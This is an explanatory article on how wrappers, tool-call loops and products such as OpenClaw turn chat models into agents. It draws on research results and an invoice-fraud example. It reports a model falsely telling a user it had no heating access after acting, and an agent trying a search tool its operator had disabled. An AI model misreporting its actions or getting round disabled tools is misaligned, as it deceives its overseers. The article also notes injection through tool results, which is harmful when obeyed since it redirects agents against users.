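# How users turn question-answering AI models into agents

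## What separates answering a question from acting

Question-answering AI models take a question or some other prompt and return only text, a score or a prediction. Examples include a basic chatbot and a hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions that change something outside the conversation, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. A question-answering model can easily become an agent, because its answer can set off an action whenever a program or person treats it as an instruction, or an office rule requires people to follow it.

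A question-answering model takes in numbers that encode the prompt and returns numbers that encode the answer. With a language model, the result is a string of characters in a computer's memory, and nothing further happens unless a person reads the string or a program uses it. For example, if the model outputs "delete the folder", the folder remains unless a person or program carries out the instruction.

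A model outputs text, so an AI agent needs another program to turn that text into actions. This program, which developers call a wrapper, scaffold or harness, runs the model repeatedly. When the model writes a structured request (a tool call), the wrapper executes it and puts the result in the model's next prompt. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models and takes actions in an environment. By that definition, a model by itself is never an agent, however capable it is.

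The same model can answer questions in one product and act in another, and the difference lies mostly in the software around it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer, among other conditions. Almost all of the 30 ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also power ordinary chatbots. The model also matters, since developers train these models to write good tool calls.

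### Two meanings of "agent"

Arguments about whether an AI model is an agent often go wrong because "agent" has two meanings. In the goal sense, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs to reach a goal. In the action sense, it is a system whose outputs become actions.

The goal sense is the older one in AI research. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of it. Agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for picking outputs) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires a video game so that the left button moves the character right. A program that trains by trying to win will learn to press the other button. A program that learned from old recordings to predict which button human players press will keep making the same predictions, because its training didn't depend on what the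 buttons do. The first program is an agent in the goal sense, but the second doesn't appear to be.

The action sense is closer to everyday speech, where an agent, such as an estate agent, does things on your behalf. In economics, principal-agent theory describes how a principal delegates tasks to an agent. The agent in this theory also has its own incentives, so the theory combines the two senses, which may be one source of the confusion.

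Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, pull the senses apart again. They decline to draw a line between agents and everything else, and list four characteristics that raise a system's degree of agency, especially in combination. Two of them match the two senses. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system behaves as if its makers had built it for a particular measurable objective. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. (The other two are long-term planning and underspecification, meaning that the operator states a goal without stating how to reach it.)

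Pursuing a goal and having direct impact are separate properties, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. A chess program picks every move in order to win, but it has no direct impact if it only prints its moves for a person to play. It is then a question-answering model that is also an agent in the sense that it pursues a goal. A fraud filter that blocks a bank card whenever a score passes some threshold has plenty of direct impact, but the score is only an estimate, and the filter need not pursue any goal.

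Public debate tends to slide past this. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent and denied that it is a tool. Margaryan's answer is that agency requires forethought, intentionality and self-reflection, and that machines currently lack them. Grant all of that, and it still settles nothing about the action sense: a bank transfer goes through whether or not the software behind it had intentions. (Whether a tool stays a tool once people put it to work is a further dispute.)

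Acting in the world also doesn't imply much initiative. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a demanding standard, under which an agent must also judge for itself whether a situation calls for any action. Most current systems lack this proactive kind of agency because they start only when something outside triggers them, typically a request, a schedule or an event. Such a system may take hundreds of steps once it is running. It is still an agent by the definition at the start of this section, which is based on action and leaves the question of goals open.

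### Four steps in any action

Any action has four steps: proposing options, choosing one, authorising it and carrying it out. When a person acts alone, these happen so close together that they hardly look separate, but organisations and machines spread them out.

Other fields divide decisions into similar steps. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide an organisation's decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. In ergonomics, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides a control task shared by a person and a computer into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The ergonomic list has no separate step for permission, and Fama and Jensen's ratification covers both picking a proposal and permitting it. With software, it is useful to separate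 picking from permitting, because a model can pick an action while a person only approves or rejects it. This section leaves out monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense because it comes after the action, when it may reveal a bad payment but is too late to prevent it.

Fama and Jensen also observe that in large corporations, professional partnerships and nonprofits, the same people usually initiate and implement a decision, while others ratify and monitor it. They explain that the initiators do not bear much of the financial effect of their decisions, so without a check they are more likely to act against the interests of those who do. In a small firm whose owner both decides and takes the loss, the separation is not worthwhile. An AI model takes no loss from a bad payment, so by this reasoning someone else should approve its proposals before they go ahead. The analogy is limited, though, because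 the theory concerns people with interests of their own, and a model may have none.

One authorisation can cover many actions. Ferreira uses the word *mandate* for a revocable authority to act on someone's behalf, and separates it from ownership, the practical power to keep a system running or shut it down. A customer may hold the mandate for an agent that a software vendor operates. A mandate can cover one task or last for years, so thousands of actions that nobody reviewed individually may rest on an authorisation given long ago.

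### Levels of automation and user roles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave engineers a scale for this division of labour in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Later writers usually cite the ten-level version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column, added here, shows which of the four steps passes to the computer.

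| Level | What the computer does | Step that passes to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Propose |
| 3 | Lists a few | Propose |
| 4 | Recommends one | Choose, if the person goes along with it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Carry out |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Authorise, by default |
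| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Authorise, outright |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | No further step, but the person sees less |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it selects to | The same |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The same |

A question-answering model, used as its makers describe it, is at levels 2 to 4. The important break is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. The computer may make the same recommendation at both levels, and the person has the same power to stop it, but if the person is at lunch, the action goes ahead only at level 6.

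Cummings (2014) explains in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that Parasuraman and two co-authors applied the levels separately to each stage of handling information, from taking it in to acting on it, whereas earlier versions had concentrated on the decision. A system can therefore gather and analyse data almost unaided and still leave the decision wholly to a person. Cummings adds that the scale mainly describes who has final authority and is much less useful for describing how person and machine work together. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* raises a related objection, that the levels assume more automation must mean less human control, when a driver who chooses to switch on automated parking has arguably given up no control. This is a fair criticism of the scale as a guide to design, but it matters less for following a single payment through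 an office, because at any given moment somebody either can stop the payment or cannot.

Feng and two co-authors built a newer scale, specifically for AI agents, based on the role left to the user. To show that this role is a design decision and not simply a result of how capable the system is, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, its tools, the computer it works on and the request the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

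- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator.** User and agent split the work. The user edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks back and can take over any of the agent's at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and comes to the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it or ask for changes but cannot take over.
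- **Approver.** The agent comes back only when it hits an obstacle or needs a signature: a password, a missing access key, a yes to the format of the final document.
- **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues distinguish a system's autonomy from what it is able to do. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has a great deal of autonomy but little capability. They also note that a user in the approver's role, with little to do except approve, may stop paying attention. They leave open how a designer might prevent meaningless approvals.

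### One invoice, four settings

A small manufacturer receives a reminder about an unpaid invoice for €4,800. The firm gives the text to a question-answering model and asks what to do. The model lists three options (pay, ask for more time, dispute the bill) and recommends paying today, to the account printed on the reminder. This is bad advice because a fraudster wrote the reminder. The supplier's real account number is in the firm's records, which the model has not seen.

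Suppose first that a careful clerk reads the model's answer. She treats it as a suggestion, opens the supplier's file, notices that the account numbers differ, and calls to check. No money moves, and the clerk, not the model, takes every step after the answer.

Now suppose the answer goes to a clerk with forty reminders to clear before lunch. The accounting screen shows the recommendation next to an "Approve" button, and when he presses it, the software sends the money. He formally authorised the payment, but he only rubber-stamped the model's choice, accepting it without forming a view of the case. Haste may not be the only reason, since people also tend to follow machine advice when other evidence points the other way. Psychologists call this automation bias.

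In another firm, the finance manager switched on an auto-accept rule months ago. If the model recommends paying an invoice under €5,000, the payment goes out at five o'clock unless someone objects. The model recommends paying one such invoice, and it is paid because no one has looked at it and so no one objects. The manager did authorise this payment in a way, but only as one of a class of payments, and never saw it.

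The last firm has put a wrapper around the model. This program monitors the inbox, passes the reminder to the model, receives the recommendation as a tool call and sends the order to the bank. It then passes the bank's confirmation back to the model, which writes an email telling the fraudster that the money is on its way.

| Setting | Chooses | Authorises | Carries out | Level of automation | Nearest user role |
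|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | 4 | Operator |
| Hurried clerk | Model, in effect | Clerk, with one click | Accounting software | 5 | Approver |
| Auto-accept rule | Model | Manager, months earlier | Accounting software | 6 | Between approver and observer |
| Wrapper | Model | Whoever gave the program access to the bank | Wrapper | 7 or higher | Observer |

The recommendation is the same in every row. The rows differ only in who or what performs the last three steps, and so in how likely somebody is to compare two account numbers.

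Neither scale captures that chance. If the careful clerk had worked from the screen with the "Approve" button, she would have been at level 5 in the approver's role, like her hurried colleague, but she would still have caught the fraud. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after a single simple approval from its user carry similar risks, even though a test of what each can do unaided would rate them differently. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm when users act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. That contrast holds for the careful clerk and the wrapper but is much weaker for the hurried clerk.

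A product can also move between rows of the table. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing assistant, offers both plain answers and autonomous web actions through a single chat window, so users may not foresee which requests will have consequences. On business platforms, a person typically builds the agent step by step, in the operator's or collaborator's role, and then sets it to run whenever an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved in the run itself. In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms in the index, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

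A question-answering model's output can therefore affect the world in three ways. A wrapper can run the model in a loop and execute the actions it outputs. Ordinary business software can carry out its recommendations by default, as the accounting system did at five o'clock. Or a person, in a public office or at home, can follow its recommendations with little checking, which requires no extra software.

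## The program loop that lets a chat model act

The wrapper that turns a chat model into an agent can be a short program. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, gets to a working one in fewer than 350 lines. Leaving out the error handling, nearly every wrapper comes down to the same loop:

```
prompt = goal + list of tools
repeat, up to a maximum number of turns:
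    text = model(prompt)
    prompt = prompt + text
    if text contains a tool call:
        result = run(tool call)
        prompt = prompt + result
    else:
        show text to the user and stop
```

The goal is whatever the user typed. The list of tools is also text, and gives each tool's name, a sentence about what it does, and the inputs it needs. For example, an entry might describe a tool named `read_temperature` that takes the name of a room and returns the room's temperature. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a value for each input in a fixed format. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the function of that name, appends the result to the prompt, and calls the model again.

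Only the `run` line affects the world, and it contains no AI. In the tutorial, the function always returns 25 without reading a thermometer, and the model's reply gives the living room temperature as 25°C.

The loop has no authorisation step, so whoever puts a tool on the list authorises every later use of it. The developer can change this by adding a line before `run` that shows the user an approval prompt.

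The wrapper has to resend the whole history each time because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Educated Guesswork demonstrates this with a bare chatbot. A user says their shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is, and the chatbot replies that it has no way of knowing. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that an ordinary agent persists over time, whereas a wrapped model only seems to persist, because someone keeps supplying it with the right text. If the wrapper shortens the history and drops an earlier decision, the next call may reverse that decision. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system is reliable or that it is an agent in the goal sense, but it can still be an agent in the action sense.

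### A question answered in five turns

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three tools for using Wikipedia. `Search` fetches the first five sentences of an article, `Lookup` finds the next sentence that contains a given phrase, and `Finish` submits an answer. One of their questions concerns the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation of the area its eastern sector extends into. The table shows the run for this question, with the longer results shortened. The researchers wrote this run by hand as an example for the model to imitate, and the model's own runs take the same form.

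| Turn | Output | What the wrapper does | Text it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | Fetches the start of the article | "The Colorado orogeny was an episode of mountain building…" |
| 2 | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | Searches within the article | "The eastern sector extends into the High Plains…" |
| 3 | `Search[High Plains]` | Fetches a page that lists two meanings | "High Plains refers to one of two distinct land regions" |
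| 4 | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | Fetches the right article | "…the High Plains rise in elevation from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft…" |
| 5 | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | Returns the answer and stops | Nothing |

The full format also has a line of reasoning before each action, and the first one here gives the order of the searches. At turn 3 the search returns the wrong kind of page. The wrapper has no code for that case, so it pastes in the result as usual, and the next action is a narrower search. A model that has picked up the pattern can recover from a poor result in the same way.

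These tools only read data, so they change nothing outside the conversation. The developer can add a tool that does change something without altering the loop. Educated Guesswork gave Mistral Small, a small open model, a `read_temperature` tool and a `turn_on_heat` tool, and asked it to turn on the heating if the living room was below 40°C. The model called `read_temperature`, got back 25, called `turn_on_heat`, and told the user that the heat was on.

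The model needed some help to act as an agent. When the request didn't mention the heating tool, the model read the temperature and then explained how to use a thermostat, as a question-answering model would. In another version, the model called the heating tool, which worked but returned an empty result instead of a confirmation. The model then told the user that it had no access to any heating system. The second failure is more worrying because the action had gone through and the user's only account of it was false. The tutorial's author chose a weak model so that it would run on an ordinary computer, and expects a better one to need less help.

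### Wrapping a model that nobody trained for tools

Developers now train chat models to output tool calls, but a wrapper can also work with a model that lacks that training. The programmer Simon Willison showed how in March 2023 in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, using a few dozen lines of Python around gpt-3.5-turbo, then OpenAI's ordinary chat model. His prompt tells the model to write a thought, then an action, then the word PAUSE. The prompt also names three tools (a calculator, Wikipedia and a search of Willison's blog) and gives one short example session. The wrapper searches the reply line by line for one that begins with "Action:", followed by a tool's name, another colon and the input. It runs the tool named in the first matching line and sends the result back to the model. It stops if no line matches, or after five turns.

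When asked for fifteen times twenty-five, the model output `calculate: 15 * 25`, the wrapper returned 375, and the model put that into a sentence. When asked whether Willison had been to Madagascar, it searched the blog, found a post about adding a museum in Antananarivo to a website, and answered that he had visited the museum, which the post did not say. Willison describes the examples as cherry-picked and the program as not very robust. For example, the calculator passes the model's text straight to a Python function that evaluates any expression, not just arithmetic.

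Parsing free text is fragile in other ways. If the model leaves out a colon, Willison's program finds no action and ends. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the program crashes. Later wrappers handle such errors better. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes one that responds to malformed output with an error message and a request to try again, and repeats this until the output is valid.

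Researchers disagree about how much a format and a few examples can teach. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that success in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, came mainly from examples that closely resembled the task. Small changes, such as putting synonyms into the examples, disrupted that success. If so, prompting alone teaches a model the format for taking actions more readily than the skill of acting well. A developer who leaves out tool training makes a model worse at using tools but does not ensure that it stays a question-answering model, because any user can still wrap it in a program loop if it can follow a written format.

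### Memory, plans and wake-ups

Most additions to the basic loop change what goes into the prompt, or when the loop starts.

Memory is text that the wrapper saves and puts back into the prompt. The simplest kind is the full history, but that grows with every turn, costs money to process, and fills up with results that no longer matter. Yang and colleagues' wrapper keeps the last five results in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line. With this method, the model solved 18% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 15% when it got the whole history. *Auto-GPT*, a popular agent program from 2023, used a running summary of its past actions. According to Grootendorst, who analyzed the program, the summary on the first turn reads "I was created". To keep information for longer, a wrapper can save notes in files or a database and copy the relevant ones into the prompt.

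A planning prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before it acts. Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a game in which the model had to find household objects and perform tasks such as heating or cleaning them. With the best of several prompts for each method, the model succeeded in 71% of games when it wrote occasional thoughts and 45% when it output only actions. Without the thoughts, it failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of where things were. The thoughts help because they become part of the prompt for the next call, though they have no effect on the game.

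The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. A developer can restart it without a user by attaching it to a timer or to an event such as an incoming email. The wrapper then calls the model with its stored notes and a standing instruction to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has such a timer. Scheduled wake-ups give the model no new abilities, but with them a person no longer has to be present even to start the loop.

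### From a browser script to a product

The loop began as a hobbyist's project. In September 2022 Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, published *natbot*, a script described only as "Drive a browser with GPT-3". GPT-3 predicted text and had not been trained to use a browser. Willison (2022) explained in *nat/natbot* that the script opened a browser and passed the model a text version of the page. The prompt listed a few commands, such as clicking on a numbered link or typing into a numbered box, and the model had to choose the next one. One of the prompt's worked examples was a restaurant booking.

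Yao and colleagues' paper followed in October. Its main experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without retraining it. With one or two examples in the prompt, the model beat systems that other researchers had trained for the same games on thousands of demonstrations. But on one set of trivia questions that needed several lookups, the loop scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% that the model reached by reasoning from memory. The researchers also saw the danger in connecting a model to live systems, so they limited it to Wikipedia and a simulated shop where it could not make real purchases.

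In December 2022, *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (Mandis, 2022) presented a less careful approach, in which a script asked GPT-3 for a command that might answer the user's question about their computer, ran whatever came back, and gave the output to GPT-3 to interpret. Mandis called running the command the "completely reckless part" and advised people not to use the tool. It would normally be described as a question-answering product, since the user asks a question and gets an answer, but each answer involves executing unreviewed code.

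By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its chat model at a tenth of the price of GPT-3, so running a model many times per task became cheap. In *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, the designer Matt Webb reports that he tried a loop, was startled that it worked, and spent half a day reading source code to find out why, but found only a prompt of a few dozen lines. *Auto-GPT*, released at the end of March, was advertised as able to pursue "whatever goal you set" by chaining calls to GPT-4. According to Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT*, GPT-4 returned a structured reply in each turn, with separate fields for its reasoning, its plan, criticism of the plan and an action, and the program extracted the action and ran it. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, from the same weeks, kept a to-do list instead. It used one prompt to carry out the first task, another to write new tasks based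 on the result, and a third to put the list in order.

In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced models fine-tuned to detect when a request needed a tool and to reply in a format that a program could read reliably. A request to email Anya about coffee, for example, would become a call to a `send_email` function. The developer's own code still ran the function. Willison, in a note on the announcement, observed that this was in effect the ReAct pattern. OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before any step with real-world impact, and warned that a tool's result could contain instructions that led the model to do something unintended. This risk arises because the loop puts the user's goal and outside text, such as a stranger's email, into the same prompt.

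Yao and colleagues had already found evidence that training would beat prompting. When they only prompted smaller versions of PaLM, the loop performed worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs, the loop performed best, and the smallest model using it outperformed a model almost eight times its size prompted with any of the four methods.

Developers still had to connect each tool to each wrapper. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for one program to list the tools it offers to another. The model doesn't have to handle the protocol itself. Educated Guesswork explains that the wrapper collects the tools from every connected program, presents them to the model as an ordinary list, and forwards each call to the right program. A developer can therefore write one calendar connection that works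 with every wrapper that supports MCP.

By then the labs were releasing the whole loop themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic had released a version of Claude that operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and OpenAI launched a browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. Coding agents followed within months, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A lab that supplies both the model and the wrapper can train the model on the format the wrapper reads, and customers no longer have to program anything.

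The loop that Friedman and Willison wrote themselves has become a component, and developers write further loops around it. In an experiment from the autumn of 2026, described in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built a research agent on top of Codex. A single call to Codex can involve many calls to the model, programs that it writes and runs, and actions in the outside environment before it returns control. Rodionov's code is a small script that starts Codex, checks whether the task is over, and tells it to continue if it isn't.

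A ready-made wrapper also comes with its own tools, and the customer may not know all of them. Rodionov switched off web search in Codex so that the agent could not look up solutions, but a second search tool remained available through another feature. The agent tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs, according to the logs, and Rodionov discarded every batch of results that contained such an attempt.

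### What a wrapper adds to the same model

Researchers measure a wrapper's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the program around it. Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A task counts as solved if the project's tests pass after the model's changes.

The first condition had no loop. A search program picked out the files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a correction in one go. It solved 2.67% of the tasks. In the second, the model worked in a loop with a standard command line, where it could look around, run code and see the results, and it solved 11%. In the third, the researchers replaced the command line with tools designed for a language model, including a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.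 The model then solved 18%. The average cost per solved task was $0.13 in the first condition, $1.46 in the second and $1.67 in the third, so almost all the extra cost came with the loop.

A poorly designed tool can be worse than no tool. One version had a search tool that showed results one at a time, as a text editor does for a human. The model paged through every result until its budget or the space in its prompt ran short. It solved 12% of tasks, compared with 15.7% when it had no search tool.

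A program can also improve on a single answer without an open-ended loop. The survey of coding wrappers in *SWE-MILE* (2026) includes Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. Its results are competitive, although the developer sets the order of the steps in advance. At the other extreme, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, with no special tools.

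The scores from 2024 are low by today's standards. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a different kind of work, using tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Each task combined simple subtasks, from one at level 1 to six at level 6. There were 50 test tasks per level, and another AI model judged success from screenshots, matching human verdicts in 88% of a sample. In the plain condition, a model received the task, the current screenshot and its own earlier thoughts, and wrote code to move the mouse or press keys. This is already a minimal loop, so the comparison measures what a more elaborate wrapper adds to a simple one.

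The elaborate wrapper, Agent S3, adds explicit planning and has the model check its intermediate steps. It roughly doubled success at level 1 for the two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 completed no tasks beyond level 3 in the plain condition, but it completed 10% of level 6 tasks with Agent S3. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5.1 in the same wrapper raised success from 36% to 62% at level 1, but only from 10% to 14% at level 6, a difference of two tasks. Humans completed 70% of a sample of tasks from the hardest level.

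Rodionov tested whether wrappers still matter for much stronger models. Every version in the study is built around Codex, which is itself a wrapper, so there is no condition without one. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to a human reference. Two general-purpose versions differ in a single instruction. One tells the agent to continue until it has finished, and the other tells it to stop and report whenever it is unsure. Nobody answers the report, and the script only reminds the agent of its goal and tells it to carry on. A third version also takes over the decision to restart a lost game, and a fourth is a wrapper that Rodionov had built earlier specifically for these games.

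| Version of the wrapper | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6-sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General, told to keep going | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| General, told to stop and report | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, with scripted restarts | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Built for these games | 53.2% | 97.9% |

The specialised wrapper organised the agent's records by level and attempt, and required it to keep a written account of how each game worked. It added no facts about the games, and the agent could have done the same unprompted with the general wrapper. The specialised wrapper raised the weaker model's score by almost 26 points and the stronger model's by about 8. The stronger model had little room to improve because it already scored 89.6% with the general wrapper. The specialised wrapper closed about four fifths of its gap to a perfect score, compared with about a third for the weaker model, so the smaller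 gain in points is not good evidence that better models make wrappers unnecessary.

The wrapper's design may matter less than these gains suggest. Better versions consistently used more computation, nearly seven times as much for the weaker model, and it is unclear from the study how much of the gain came from the extra computation alone. The effect also depended on the task. The instruction to stop and report improved results in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but it made little difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line jobs, where the strongest model scored 85% to 87% with both general versions.

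Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one, and allowing more effort, added 62 points to the plainest version, far more than any change of wrapper did. A wrapper can make a model act much better, but most of the competence comes from the model. A user who wrapped a chat model two years ago gets a more capable agent by swapping in a newer model, without changing the code.

### How errors add up over many steps

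When a chat model runs in a loop, each mistake becomes part of the prompt for every later step. The standard way to illustrate the effect is to assume that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that steps fail independently, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. With 98% success per step and 50 steps, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Small improvements in the model greatly raise this figure. With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of finishing rises to 61%, and with 99.9% it rises to 95%. This is one reason agents can seem useless for some kinds of task and then fairly dependable a model or two later.

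Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this arithmetic underestimates how often real agents succeed. With GPT-5.1 and Agent S3, success was 62% at level 1, where tasks took about 5 steps on average, and 14% at level 6, where they took about 45. If each stretch of 5 steps had an independent 62% chance of success, a 45-step task would succeed only about 1% of the time. Part of the difference may be that some tasks are beyond the agent from the first step while others suit it throughout, so failures cluster in the same tasks. The other part is that many errors can be corrected.

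Retries help if the wrapper or the model detects that something went wrong. Suppose the agent that succeeds at 98% of steps can repeat any failed step once. If it detects every failure, its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 98%. If it detects only half of them, the chance is about 60%. Detecting failures matters as much as being able to try again. Software is a favourable case because compilers and tests report many errors immediately, and a programmer can usually undo a change. The editor in Yang and colleagues' wrapper discards any edit with a syntax error and shows the model what was wrong.

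Trying again helps less if the agent repeats its first attempt. Yao and colleagues found runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and Xie and colleagues saw agents click repeatedly on the same wrong spot. Rodionov's instruction to stop and report may work partly by interrupting such runs, though the study did not test this separately.

Some errors also produce no sign of failure. In the invoice example, the bank's confirmation goes into the prompt as the result of a successful tool call, so there is no failed call to retry.

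## Open-source personal agents and the people who run them

People who want an agent no longer have to write a wrapper or use one sold by an AI company. They can install OpenClaw, a free, open-source wrapper, on their own machines and connect it to their email, files and chat apps. The model is often a commercial one, such as Claude or GPT, but the company that trained it supplies only the text it generates, and the user provides everything else, including the passwords.

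The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 by building a WhatsApp relay with Claude Code over a weekend. The relay grew into an assistant named ClawdBot, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

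### The parts of OpenClaw

The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. It waits for an event, such as a message or a timer, and then starts the usual loop of model calls and tool calls. According to OpenClaw's documentation, scheduled jobs don't run if the Gateway is off.

Users give it instructions through messaging apps they already have, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage, so a message sent from a phone on a train can start work on a computer at home. The Gateway filters incoming messages by sender, for example by checking the sender against a list of approved accounts.

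OpenClaw contains no language model. The user picks one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, or runs one locally, and can switch models mid-conversation with a typed command. This limits the effect of any one developer's efforts to keep its model from acting, because the user can connect the same installation to a different model.

The agent's character and memory are stored in text files. On first use, in a step known as hatching, the agent asks its owner a series of questions and stores the answers, such as its own name and how to address the owner. Lasting facts go into one file and each day's notes into another, and the program copies the relevant parts into the prompt. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that such files guide the model but don't enforce anything. If the owner writes "never email my boss" in one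 of them, the line is only more text in the prompt, and later text can outweigh it. The agent can also open files outside its working folder unless the owner switches on a sandbox (an isolated area for running programs).

The periodic wake-up was originally called the heartbeat. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, the Gateway prompted the model every 30 minutes by default to read and follow a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code word and the Gateway discarded the reply, so the owner saw nothing. If the owner had never written a checklist, the check still ran and the model decided what to do. This comes close to Ferreira's demanding standard, under which an agent judges for itself whether a situation calls for action, although a timer still starts every check.

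OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a newer design that replaces the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs. The first setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes until the owner edits or deletes it. The owner can now see and change the schedule more easily, but each job still runs the model.

The last part is the skill, a set of written instructions for a task, sometimes with programs attached. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, a public registry. Pirch and colleagues warn against thinking of a skill as a fixed procedure, because the model chooses its tool calls each time it reads the instructions and may act differently from one use to the next.

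Pirch and colleagues illustrate this process with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The Gateway accepts the message, and the program builds a prompt from the request, the chat history, the tool descriptions and the user's location, which it takes from memory. The model calls a weather tool and then a spreadsheet tool, and the Gateway sends a confirmation back to the chat.

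Users can easily go from asking questions to delegating actions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. A question-answering model could produce both if someone pasted in the conversations, but OpenClaw can also schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages on the list. For sales messages and advertising, OpenClaw's documentation recommends letting the agent draft while the user approves, but owners can set up the agent to send messages itself.

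OpenClaw also has many imitators. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 similar projects, including versions for old phones and for tiny chips that cost a few dollars. Anyone who lost access to OpenClaw or objected to its design could install one of these instead.

### Stars, agents and people

People usually measure OpenClaw's growth by its number of stars on GitHub, which hosts its code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 24 November 2025 and recorded 117,532 stars on 30 January 2026. Weidener and colleagues counted over 179,000 in February. By May the total had passed 360,000, making OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, and by August it had passed 370,000. Growth had clearly slowed by the summer, even allowing for rounding in the last two figures.

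OpenClaw's star count on GitHub is good evidence of attention but poor evidence of how many people use it. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with one click. It doesn't show that the person installed the program, and it usually stays after they lose interest. People can also run OpenClaw without starring it.

The number of registered agents is also a poor measure of how many people run them, as Moltbook showed. Matt Schlicht launched this social network for AI agents on 28 January 2026, and humans were only allowed to read it. Within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled them, or roughly 88 agents per person. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

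### A registry that outgrew its checks

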